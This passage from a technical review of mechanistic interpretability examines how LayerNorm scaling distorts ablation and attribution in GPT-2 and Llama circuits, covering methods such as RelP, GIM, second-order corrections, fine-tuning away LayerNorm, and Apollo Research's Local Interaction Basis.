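### Backup heads with the scale frozen

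If every ablation amplifies the remaining components, some components that look like backups may just be ordinary components with amplified outputs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested this on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". Earlier work found three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads that take over when those three are missing.

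The intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three primary heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, although their combined direct effect was 2.52. The direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Rescaling alone can't explain these changes, because it multiplies all direct effects by the same positive number and so can't turn a negative total into a positive one.

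To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed. They scored each head by how much its effect on the output distribution grew when the primary heads were removed. This score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Chance would be 0.5.

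They then repeated the ablations with the scale of every LayerNorm frozen at its value from the intact run:

| Measure | Normal LayerNorm | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the known backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average growth of the backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth of the other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Normalisation made the backups harder to pick out, but it didn't create them. They kept 81% of their growth when LayerNorm's scale was frozen, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of it. The average for the other heads fell by more, which is why the backups stood out better. Freezing LayerNorm's mean as well gave a similar AUC of 0.978.

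Two further experiments support the view that the backups are real. After ablating the primary heads, Gong and colleagues fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run so that they couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by another 0.57. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, whereas they should have exposed the same backups if the growth came from the general disturbance.

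This is strong evidence for one circuit in one small model, but it doesn't show how much rescaling contributes elsewhere. The 19% loss of growth also isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the 19% is a share of the growth in a head's importance and the 30% is a share of a direct effect.

### Is the scale nearly constant?

Many researchers treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant. The main support for this is Heimersheim's observation, in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), that the scale in GPT-2 small varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it is often much larger. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's activation vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 and is typically close to ten times that of other tokens.

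The scale also differs between layers. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per layer on average, or about eightfold over its 48 layers. So a constant can work only if each layer has its own, with a separate value for the unusual tokens.

The unmodified GPT-2 small doesn't work if its LayerNorm scales are held constant. Heimersheim replaced them with constants averaged over a few prompts. When he replaced them in every layer at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, even with fine-tuning. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Replacing the scales gradually while fine-tuning did work, and Heimersheim concludes that treating LayerNorm as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. But the original model may still have used the varying scales, even though it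 could learn to work without them.

Even if the layer normalisation scale were the same on every normal prompt, it could still shrink whenever a researcher removes a component, as it did in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. Low variation across prompts is therefore weak evidence that ablations are free of self-repair.

For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues computed the direct effect on the correct token's logit twice, first with a frozen scale and then with the scale recomputed after subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The average gap was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), a large error for a supposedly constant factor. However, because they measured only the correct token's logit, part of this gap could be a shift shared by all logits, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Rushing and Nanda remove such shifts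 by subtracting the average logit before measuring.

A trained network could also use the varying scale as part of its computation. Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* points out that normalisation bends lines and planes even though it keeps each vector's direction, and reports that a network with normalisation as its only nonlinearity can learn to classify handwritten digits. For example, when RMSNorm is applied to the vector (t, 1), the second output is 1.414 for t = 0 and 0.447 for both t = 3 and t = −3. It therefore separates extreme values of t from typical ones, even though the second input is always 1.

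Some evidence suggests that language models do this. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) argues that the LayerNorm variance in GPT-2 acts like an if-then condition on token positions. Baroni and colleagues studied "confidence neurons", neurons in the last MLP layer that have large weights but affect all logits about equally. Like component C in the example, such a neuron has little direct influence on which token gets the highest logit, but it can increase the norm of the residual stream, which makes LayerNorm shrink the differences between logits. Mean-ablating the three strongest confidence neurons raised the loss in GPT-2 medium but had no such effect in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning caused part of this difference, since the effect was also weaker in a fine-tuned control model that kept LayerNorm.

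The importance of these neurons seems to depend on model size. A companion post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the three strongest in GPT-2 XL had about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 small, and raised the model's confidence instead of lowering it. An attribution that freezes the scale would miss this pathway in both models.

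## Ways of handling normalisation in ablation and attribution

The usual way to handle the normalisation scale is to hold it fixed. In the earlier example, where component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), this turns the readout into (x₁ + x₂)/3.536. B's gradient times activation is then 4/3.536 = 1.131, which is its direct effect, compared with −0.136 when the scale is allowed to vary. But ablating B and recomputing the scale lowers the readout by only 0.566. Attribution with a fixed scale therefore measures B's contribution to the intact run, which is different from how much the readout falls when B is removed.

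Researchers have also retrained models to work without normalisation, or left the network as it is and computed a better estimate of each ablation.

### Freezing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, extend the idea to every nonlinear step of a transformer. RelP is attribution patching with a modified gradient. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score backwards from the output and divides it among each layer's inputs, keeping the total constant. For a Llama model, Arora and colleagues use these rules:

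```
RMSNorm          x_i / [√(mean(x²) + ε)]
SiLU             x_i · [sigmoid(x_i)]
attention        Σ_j [A_ij] v_j
product u · w    ½ u·w + ½ [u·w]
```

The software computes the numbers in square brackets as usual on the forward pass, but treats them as constants on the backward pass. Each line has the same value as the step it replaces, so the activations and logits are exactly those of the original model. The derivatives are those of a different model, in which the scale, attention weights and sigmoid values are fixed at their values for this prompt, so it responds to changes differently from the original.

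SiLU, the activation function in Llama's MLPs, shows why someone might prefer the modified derivative. At x = −1.278, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 and its derivative is zero, so gradient times activation assigns the input an attribution of zero. The RelP rule assigns it the full −0.278.

The half rule for products halves the gradient to correct double counting. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 enters a product twice, as 4 × 3 and as 5 × 3. The product is 180, but gradient times activation gives 360 because it counts the input once for each factor. Halving the gradient gives 180. For the earlier function x₁x₂ at (3, 1), the half rule gives 1.5 and 1.5 in the original basis and 4 and −1 in the 45-degree basis, the same as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification, because a single upstream component may contribute much more to one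 factor than to the other.

Freezing also makes changes of basis easier, because dividing by a fixed number commutes with every matrix. Stretching a coordinate therefore causes no error here, although it did with the real RMSNorm. Apart from the half rule, the frozen model is linear, so gradient times activation, integrated gradients and zero ablation all give a coordinate the same score. That score still depends on the basis, and it describes the frozen model rather than the original network.

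Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models with 100 prompt pairs of the Mary-and-John kind. They compared its estimates with the results of activation patching, which replaces each activation and reruns the model. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

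We can't tell from these correlations how much the frozen scale helped, because RelP changes all the rules at once. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so swapping activations between them probably changes the norm of the residual stream very little. If so, the ordinary derivative of RMSNorm is already close to the frozen one, and most of the gain may come from the other rules. The correlations would also be the same if all the estimates were too large by the same factor.

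### Testing the frozen scale separately

Edin and colleagues tested the frozen scale separately. Their method, GIM, combines the frozen scale with the halving of products and a modified softmax gradient. The softmax change addresses the problem described earlier, where two tokens with the same value vector hide each other's importance. On the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even, so fewer gradients cancel.

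On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test for circuit-finding methods, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. This score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so a value above 1 means that the circuits show the behaviour more strongly than the full model does. On a second measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing components that help from components that hurt, which only the first measure rewards. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark, but Edin and colleagues didn't compare GIM with it.

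Edin and colleagues removed one part of GIM at a time to see what each adds. They tested attribution scores for input tokens, which take less compute to test than circuits, on five models and six datasets. Two tests measured how far the prediction falls, one after removing the highest-scoring tokens and the other after keeping only those tokens.

Without the frozen scale, GIM did worse on the first test in 22 of the 30 combinations and on the second in 29. For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the first score fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Qwen 2.5 3B was the exception, as its first score stayed the same or rose on all six datasets. Edin and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to circuits because the gradients are the same. This is plausible, but these tests were on tokens, which are the model's inputs, while a circuit test ablates components in the middle of the network, where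 self-repair occurs.

### What a frozen model cannot explain

Freezing the scale leaves out any effect a component has by changing the scale. Component C in the earlier example acts by lengthening the residual stream vector, as GPT-2's confidence neurons do, so it gets a score of exactly zero when the scale is frozen.

Arora and colleagues use the frozen model only to choose the circuit. They run the final ablation tests on the original model, so a circuit that works only in the frozen model would fail them.

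This is a good safeguard against accepting a wrong circuit, but it doesn't put C back into the explanation. If leaving C out changes the faithfulness score, the researcher learns that something is missing, but not what. A test that counts correct answers may not detect the omission at all, because the last normalisation layer rescales all the logits together. A component like C can therefore change the model's confidence without changing which token comes first (leaving aside constant terms). Bushnaq and colleagues keep such effects visible by making the variance a separate node in the Local Interaction Basis.

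Freezing the attention weights may hide even more. In the circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts, some heads suppress the repeated name by altering the queries of the later heads that copy a name to the output, which changes where those heads attend. If the attention weights are constants, no credit flows back through the queries and keys, and this connection disappears from the attribution.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also hold the attention weights and MLP activations at their values from the original run, but they keep this connection. Their method, UNPACK, passes a head's credit backwards in three equal parts, through its queries, keys and values. On 100 such prompts in GPT-2 small, it recovered three known connections between groups of heads. The expected group appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. However,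 the equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model justifies it.

Chen and colleagues also found that contribution differs from causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. On matched prompts without the task, known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the rate for first-layer components hardly changed. They compare the first-layer components to a bias term, which adds the same thing regardless of the input. Attribution patching and RelP partly avoid this problem because they multiply the gradient by the difference in activations between two prompts, which cancels out constant contributions.

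### Freezing the scale during an ablation

RelP and GIM freeze the normalisation scale only while computing gradients. Gong and colleagues also froze it on the forward pass during ablations, when they tested GPT-2's backup heads. Reusing the scales from the intact run changes the model much less than using one average scale for all prompts, which severely damaged GPT-2 small in Heimersheim's experiments. If nothing is ablated, reusing the scales leaves the output exactly the same.

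With a frozen scale, the network no longer computes its original function after an ablation. In the example, ablating B lowers the readout by 1.131, instead of 0.566 when the scale is recomputed. Freezing the scale helps with edge ablation because removing one edge no longer rescales all the other edges into the same component. But the next layer now receives (3, 0)/3.536 = (0.849, 0), which has length 0.849. Without the gain and ε, RMSNorm always produces vectors of length √d, which is 1.414 here, so the next layer gets a shorter input than any it receives in normal use.

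It makes sense to run the ablation both with the normalisation scale recomputed, as in an ordinary ablation, and with the scale held fixed. The ordinary ablation measures the effect of losing the component, and the difference between the two runs measures the part of that effect that passes through the scale.

### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Baroni and colleagues remove the problem by changing the model. They replace each LayerNorm's varying scale with a constant, which makes the layer linear, and then fine-tune the model until it works again.

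Like Heimersheim, they remove the normalisation one step at a time. They treat the normalisation before the queries and keys, the values, the MLP and the final matrix as separate layers. They start with the one before the first MLP, fine-tune for a fixed number of steps, and move on to the next MLP. They replace each layer's scale with its current average over the training text. The loss usually jumps after each removal and then recovers. To keep training stable, they add a penalty that pushes the scale at the final layer towards the same value for all tokens.

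Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and took between 300 and 800 steps. The table gives the loss on a filtered collection of text. The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
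| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The drop in performance is small, but longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate it. The result also depends on the filter, which removes sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text. On the unfiltered data, the largest model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01), so the high average came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

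The average error in estimates of each attention head's direct effect was 49% in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control and zero in the version without LayerNorm. It has to be zero in this version because a direct effect passes only through the final normalisation, which is now linear, and the final matrix. This version also allows more changes of basis. Only linear steps remain between the stream and the matrices that read it, so those matrices can absorb any invertible change of the stream's basis, not just a rotation.

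Attribution patching, as mentioned earlier, did not become more accurate, at least for swaps between similar prompts.

### Does a finding about the new model apply to the original?

Baroni and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models have similar internals to the originals and can stand in for them, though only with caution. Two of their results give some support for this. When they swapped residual-stream activations between prompts, the effects at each layer and position looked much the same in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The three strongest confidence neurons, identified by their weights, were also the same in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium.

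But those neurons no longer had any effect in the model without LayerNorm. This model was also more confident, as the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The first token's vector kept a length of roughly 300 to 500 instead of growing to about 3,600, and the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on that token fell from 55% to 45%.

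Findings about where the information for a task is located in the network therefore have a fair chance of carrying over to the original model. Findings about confidence or the first token don't, nor does the exact size of a direct effect, because the original has no fixed scale for computing it. Researchers who find a circuit in the fine-tuned model can test it by ablating the same components in the original. If the effects match, the evidence for the claim comes from the original model, and the fine-tuned model was only used to find the circuit.

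### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, question whether repairing individual nonlinear steps is the right approach. Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch makes. Then

```
M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
```

The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a, and it measures how fast the gradient changes as a changes. Since M includes everything between the component and the output, H depends on the whole downstream network.

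Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with the curvature of the activation function at the patched neuron itself. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

They instead compute the second term directly. H would be far too large to write down, but the calculation requires only the product Hδ. The software computes the gradient ∇M, then differentiates the single number ∇M·δ with respect to a, which gives Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. For large patches, they divide δ into several steps and apply the same formula at each.

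In the example with A and B, the methods give these values for the change in the readout when B goes to zero:

| Method | Change in readout |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.136 |
| One-step correction | −0.005 |
| Five-step correction | −0.547 |
| Frozen scale | −1.131 |
| Actual ablation | −0.566 |

The five-step correction comes close to the true effect of an ablation, including the compensation by the normalisation scale. Freezing the scale overestimates this effect because it deliberately leaves that compensation out. The correction is therefore better for measuring the effect of an ablation, and freezing the scale is better for measuring only the direct effect.

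On trained models, the correction works very well in some cases and poorly in others. The next table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John prompts | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
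| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary-and-John prompts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John prompts | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step makes the estimate worse. The factual prompts, where the comparison prompt has one token replaced by a random one, are hard for every method. In the smaller models, ten-step integrated gradients also left errors of 32% to 64% on these prompts. With enough steps, that method should give the exact effect of patching a head, so either ten steps are far too few or something besides curvature contributes to the error.

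Across all heads rather than just the top five, the typical error fell by 72% to 90%. For MLP neurons patched before the activation function, it fell by 56% to 67%. Patches made after the activation function were already accurate to within about 4% to 6%, and the correction hardly helped.

The same calculation gives a warning sign, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. For B this ratio is 0.141/0.136, or about 1, which is a reason to distrust the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The ratio for a given patch is the same in every basis, because the patch moves the activation by the same vector. If the patch changes a single coordinate, though, that vector depends on which basis the coordinate belongs to.

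Zhang and Wang conclude that local fixes, including GIM, are structurally incomplete. GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is weak evidence against freezing the scale, because Zhang and Wang mention only the change to the softmax gradient when describing how they ran GIM. GIM is also designed to estimate the joint effect of several changes, not the effect of patching one head, and they accept that their result doesn't invalidate it for that purpose. In a separate test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and the one-step correction lowered it to 1.0%.

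"Local" can refer either to the patched neuron or to each step between it and the output. Zhang and Wang's measurements show that curvature at the patched neuron is a poor guide to the error. RelP modifies the gradient at every nonlinear step on the way to the output, and GIM does so at the softmax, the normalisation layers and the products, so both methods change the estimated response of the downstream network. RelP's correlation of 0.956 suggests that this can work well, but Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. Their result does show that good behaviour at each step doesn't guarantee a good estimate over the whole path, so RelP scores need checking against real ablations.

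The correction also doesn't show which downstream steps cause the error. Zhang and Wang treat LayerNorm as nearly linear in normal operation, which fits with Baroni and colleagues' result, but they don't measure how much of the error comes from it. They correct each component separately, whereas a circuit test ablates many together, which adds a term for every pair of components. Computing all of those terms would take far too long.

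| Treatment | Same function as the original? | Same gradients? | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale frozen for gradients only (RelP, GIM) | Yes | No | Effects through the scale and, in RelP, through the choice of where to attend |
| Scale frozen during ablation | Only until something is ablated | No | How the network responds when the scale adjusts |
| LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning | No | No, they belong to a new model | Whether the original works the same way, especially for confidence and the first token |
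| Second-order correction | Yes | Yes, with second derivatives added | Which later steps cause the curvature, and the joint effects of several patches |
| Ablation in the unmodified model | Yes, apart from the ablation itself | Uses none | How much of the effect is compensation by other components |

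## The Local Interaction Basis: edge ablation tested in a new basis

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research combined a change of basis, attribution scores and edge ablation, and applied the method to whole networks. They hoped their Local Interaction Basis (LIB) would give interpretable features with few connections between adjacent layers. LIB gave fewer connections in small networks, but in GPT-2 it did little better than principal components.

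The method assumes that a network has no more features than dimensions. In that case, an ordinary basis could give every feature its own coordinate, even if the neurons don't. Bushnaq and colleagues set aside the rival idea, superposition, because it needs a more complex description.

### Directions that make no difference

Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that this freedom hides a network's structure. Suppose two coordinates x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input. A later layer can then compute 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ or 2x₂ and get the same result, so its weights don't reveal which coordinate matters. If a researcher replaces x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference, the difference is always zero. Dropping it leaves one connection, from the sum, which is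 the same in all three versions.

LIB removes directions along which the activations never vary and directions that never affect the next layer. The theory paper also describes a freedom that LIB doesn't remove, which arises when several ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs.

### Building the basis

Bushnaq and colleagues start at the last layer, where they centre the activations and rotate to the principal components. They then work backwards. At each earlier layer they take these steps:

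1. Subtract the average activation and rotate to the principal components.
2. Drop components with practically no variance, and rescale the others to a variance of 1. This rescaling is called whitening.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian J, which holds the derivative of each feature in the next layer with respect to each whitened coordinate. The next layer's features are already in their new basis.
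4. Average JᵀJ over the data to get a matrix M, and rotate to its eigenvectors. These are the singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked together, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the next layer responds to that direction.
5. Drop directions with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Whitening has to come before the second rotation because whitened coordinates stay uncorrelated, with equal variance, under any rotation. The second rotation can therefore be chosen using the Jacobian without bringing correlations back.

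For example, let the principal components x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations 3 and 1, and let the next layer compute only x₁ + 3x₂. The whitened coordinates are x₁/3 and x₂, and the next layer multiplies each of them by 3. M therefore has the eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 18, and the perpendicular direction has eigenvalue 0. After the last step, a single feature remains:

```
√18 · (x₁/3 + x₂)/√2 = x₁ + 3x₂
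```

This is exactly what the next layer reads, so LIB needs one edge where principal components need two. The feature's reading direction is (1, 3), but its writing direction is (0.5, 0.17), so ablating it moves the activation in a quite different direction from the one it reads.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that if all layers are linear, each feature connects to at most one feature in the next layer. This guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear layers, and they say they haven't proved that LIB always gives the sparsest connections.

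The theory paper also shows that the final features don't depend on the starting coordinates, apart from reflections, provided that no two eigenvalues of M are equal. Suppose the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer undoes this. After whitening, the original and transformed activations have the same covariance, so they can differ only by a rotation, and the eigenvectors of M rotate with them. Principal components do depend on the starting coordinates, because stretching one coordinate can change which directions vary most.

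### Searching for the fewest edges

The size of an edge is the root mean square of its integrated-gradients scores over the dataset. To find how many edges a layer needs, the researchers sort them by size and delete the smallest, using the edge-ablation procedure described earlier. They use a binary search of 10 to 20 rounds to find how many edges they can delete before performance falls below a chosen threshold.

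The resulting count is an upper limit on the number of edges needed, because a small edge may matter more than a large one. The ranking may also favour LIB. LIB scales each feature by its importance for the next layer, so edges into unimportant features are small and the search deletes them early. Principal components don't have this scaling, so they may need more edges partly because the search deletes their edges in a worse order.

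The search is also run on one pair of layers at a time, so it doesn't show that the network would still work if the deletions were made in every layer at once.

### LayerNorm as two simple steps

LayerNorm makes this kind of graph dense, because its scale links every input feature to every output feature. With 768 features on each side (the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream), a normalisation layer can have 768 × 768 = 589,824 edges.

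Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the normalisation into two steps. The first computes the variance and adds it to the residual stream as a separate feature. The second uses the variance to normalise the other features. The variance is excluded from the change of basis, so no rotation can mix it with the other features. If those features keep the same basis throughout, each step needs 768 edges from a feature to its own copy and 768 edges to or from the variance, so the two steps need 3,072 edges in total. The network still computes the same function.

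A separate node also allows finer ablations. In the earlier example, component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the readout adds the two normalised coordinates. With a node for the scale, a researcher can cut B's influence on the scale and its direct contribution separately:

| Edges cut from B | Scale | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.536 | 1.980 |
| Direct contribution only | 3.536 | 0.849 |
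| Influence on the scale only | 2.121 | 3.300 |
| Both | 2.121 | 1.414 |

Cutting only the direct contribution has the same effect as freezing the scale, and cutting both edges has the same effect as ordinary ablation. Normalisation still compensates, but this compensation now has its own path in the graph.

The researchers show the graph for block 6 of GPT-2 small and report that other blocks look similar. Most edges through the LayerNorm steps connected one feature to one feature. The exceptions were the edges at the variance node, which received input from every feature and influenced every output feature. The node's strongest input was the first LIB feature, which separates the first token of a sequence from the rest.

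That strong edge probably reflects the unusual length of the first token's vector, so we may learn little from it about ordinary tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector is ten times as long as the others, which gives it about a hundred times their variance. If its attribution is also a hundred times as large as theirs, the first token contributes 100² = 10,000 to the sum of squares, while the other 1,023 tokens in a full sequence contribute about 1,023 together. The first token could therefore account for most of the edge's size.

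The one-to-one edges are also weak evidence about GPT-2. LIB connects features one to one across linear layers by design. Copying a feature is linear, and dividing by a nearly constant scale is close to linear, so we would expect this pattern whatever the model had learned. The researchers report attributions for the variance node but no separate ablations of its edges, so we don't know how much the model's output depends on those edges.

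### Results against principal components

| Networks | Performance to preserve | LIB compared with principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Five modular-addition transformers | More than 99.9% accuracy | Fewer edges across attention in all five, across the MLP in three |
| Five CIFAR-10 classifiers | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points | Fewer edges between all layers in all five |
| TinyStories-1M | Loss within 0.1 of the original | Fewer edges in every attention and MLP layer |
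| GPT-2 small | Loss within 0.1 of the original | Slightly fewer edges in most MLP layers and some early attention layers |

The modular-addition transformers have one layer and no LayerNorm. They add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. Such networks tend to solve the task with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. Researchers already knew this, so they could check the features against that algorithm.

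LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that vary but that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the first 25 features between attention and the MLP in each of the five networks. They counted 14 principal components that seemed irrelevant to later layers, and 3 LIB features.

The features themselves were no clearer. The researchers counted how many of the top features got more than 90% of their variance from a single wave. In four of the networks combined, 61 LIB features and 63 principal components did. LIB had clearly more only in the fifth network, with 13 to 5. An algorithm for finding groups of connected features mostly separated the main frequencies in one network, which the researchers had picked as the clearest example, but didn't do so reliably in the others.

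The researchers also tried a global variant of LIB, which is closer to the original theory and uses derivatives of the last layer's features instead of the next layer's. In the modular-addition test, it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version. The results on TinyStories-1M were similar too, so they kept the local version, which takes less computation.

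### The animal-vehicle direction

LIB gave its clearest result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five classifiers have two hidden layers of 60 neurons each and reach only 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, compared with 41% for a simple regression on the pixels. In the network the paper describes in detail, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to preserve the accuracy, although the two hidden layers alone have 3,600 possible edges between them.

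In each layer, LIB found one direction that separates animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer does so with an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. Principal components spread the same information over several directions.

The animal-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To test whether the rest was noise, the researchers replaced each image's value with the average for its true group, animal or vehicle. The network's accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles, but weaker evidence that the remaining variation is noise. The replacement also gives the network information about each image's true group, and the gain from that could hide a smaller loss of useful information.

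### Sparse edges without clear features

In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80% to 95% of the edges in a layer with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. This is a modest result, because with 768 features on each side, deleting 95% of the edges still leaves more than 29,000. They also acknowledge that the permitted rise in loss is large.

The researchers could interpret the first four LIB features, which track a token's position in the text. Position explained about 97% of their variance. One marks the first token, another grows steadily along the sequence, and the other two rise and fall in waves. The first two had strong edges to most outputs of the attention layer, which makes sense because attention often depends on position.

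They couldn't make much sense of the rest of the graph. One feature responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to other text. The top examples for another were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which didn't explain when the feature took moderate values. Principal components gave very similar results, so the slightly sparser edges didn't improve interpretability.

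LIB had a more consistent advantage in TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. This may be because the method suits the smaller model better, or because the researchers used far more data to compute that model's basis. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data. They argue that even if the share of removable edges rose from about 80% to 90%, the graph would still be too dense for their purposes.

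### Why LIB failed on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect their basic assumption was wrong and that language models have more features than dimensions. If three features share a two-dimensional space, no basis of two directions can give each feature its own coordinate. Their suspicion is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly.

Too little data could also have mixed features together in the basis. Suppose two features have importance 1.02 and 1.00, and M should be diagonal. A sampling error of only 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries turns both eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees, which mixes the features. A network with hundreds of directions could easily have many with similar importance. The researchers computed GPT-2's Jacobians on 512,000 tokens and TinyStories-1M's on 10 million. Nobody has shown that sampling error mixed GPT-2's features in this way.

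The results also don't show whether splitting LayerNorm works well. The modular-addition and CIFAR-10 networks have no LayerNorm, so LIB's success there doesn't test the split. The two language models have LayerNorm, but they differ from the small networks in many other ways, so we can't attribute their poor results to the split. The TinyStories-1M result shows only that a sparser graph is possible with a separate variance node.

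Principal components were the only baseline. Many edges in a large network may be unnecessary in any basis, so without the same search in the original coordinates or in a random rotation, we can't tell how much of the sparsity came from the choice of basis.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Four of the LIB researchers, Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Mendel, went on to decompose a network's weights with Lee Sharkey in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method learns components that add up to the weights, trained so that each input needs only a few. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, this first method uses attribution scores to choose the components for each input.

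Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses simpler pieces, each belonging to one weight matrix. It also trains a separate function to predict which pieces an input needs, instead of relying on attributions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and RMSNorm. It writes each weight matrix as

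```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + Δ
```

Each piece has a reading direction v and a writing direction u, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Unlike LIB, the method can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. The trained decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces across 24 matrices, of which 205 are needed for an average token. Each matrix has about 415 active pieces on average, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Some matrices may have many more, but the total is not evidence that LIB failed for lack of extra directions.

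### Does this avoid choosing an activation basis?

Parameter decomposition removes one difficulty with oblique bases. Deleting a piece changes the matrix's output by

```
−u (v·x)
```

This depends only on u and v, whereas in an oblique basis it would also depend on the other directions. Rotating the activations rotates v with them, so v·x stays the same. A researcher can therefore ablate a piece without first choosing coordinates for x.

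But a matrix can be split into pieces in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ for any two perpendicular unit vectors q₁ and q₂, and the weights alone don't determine which pair to use. Training produces a split in which few pieces matter for each input, so the directions now depend on the training objective. The 2026 paper describes the components as "effectively just a different set of coordinates" for the weights.

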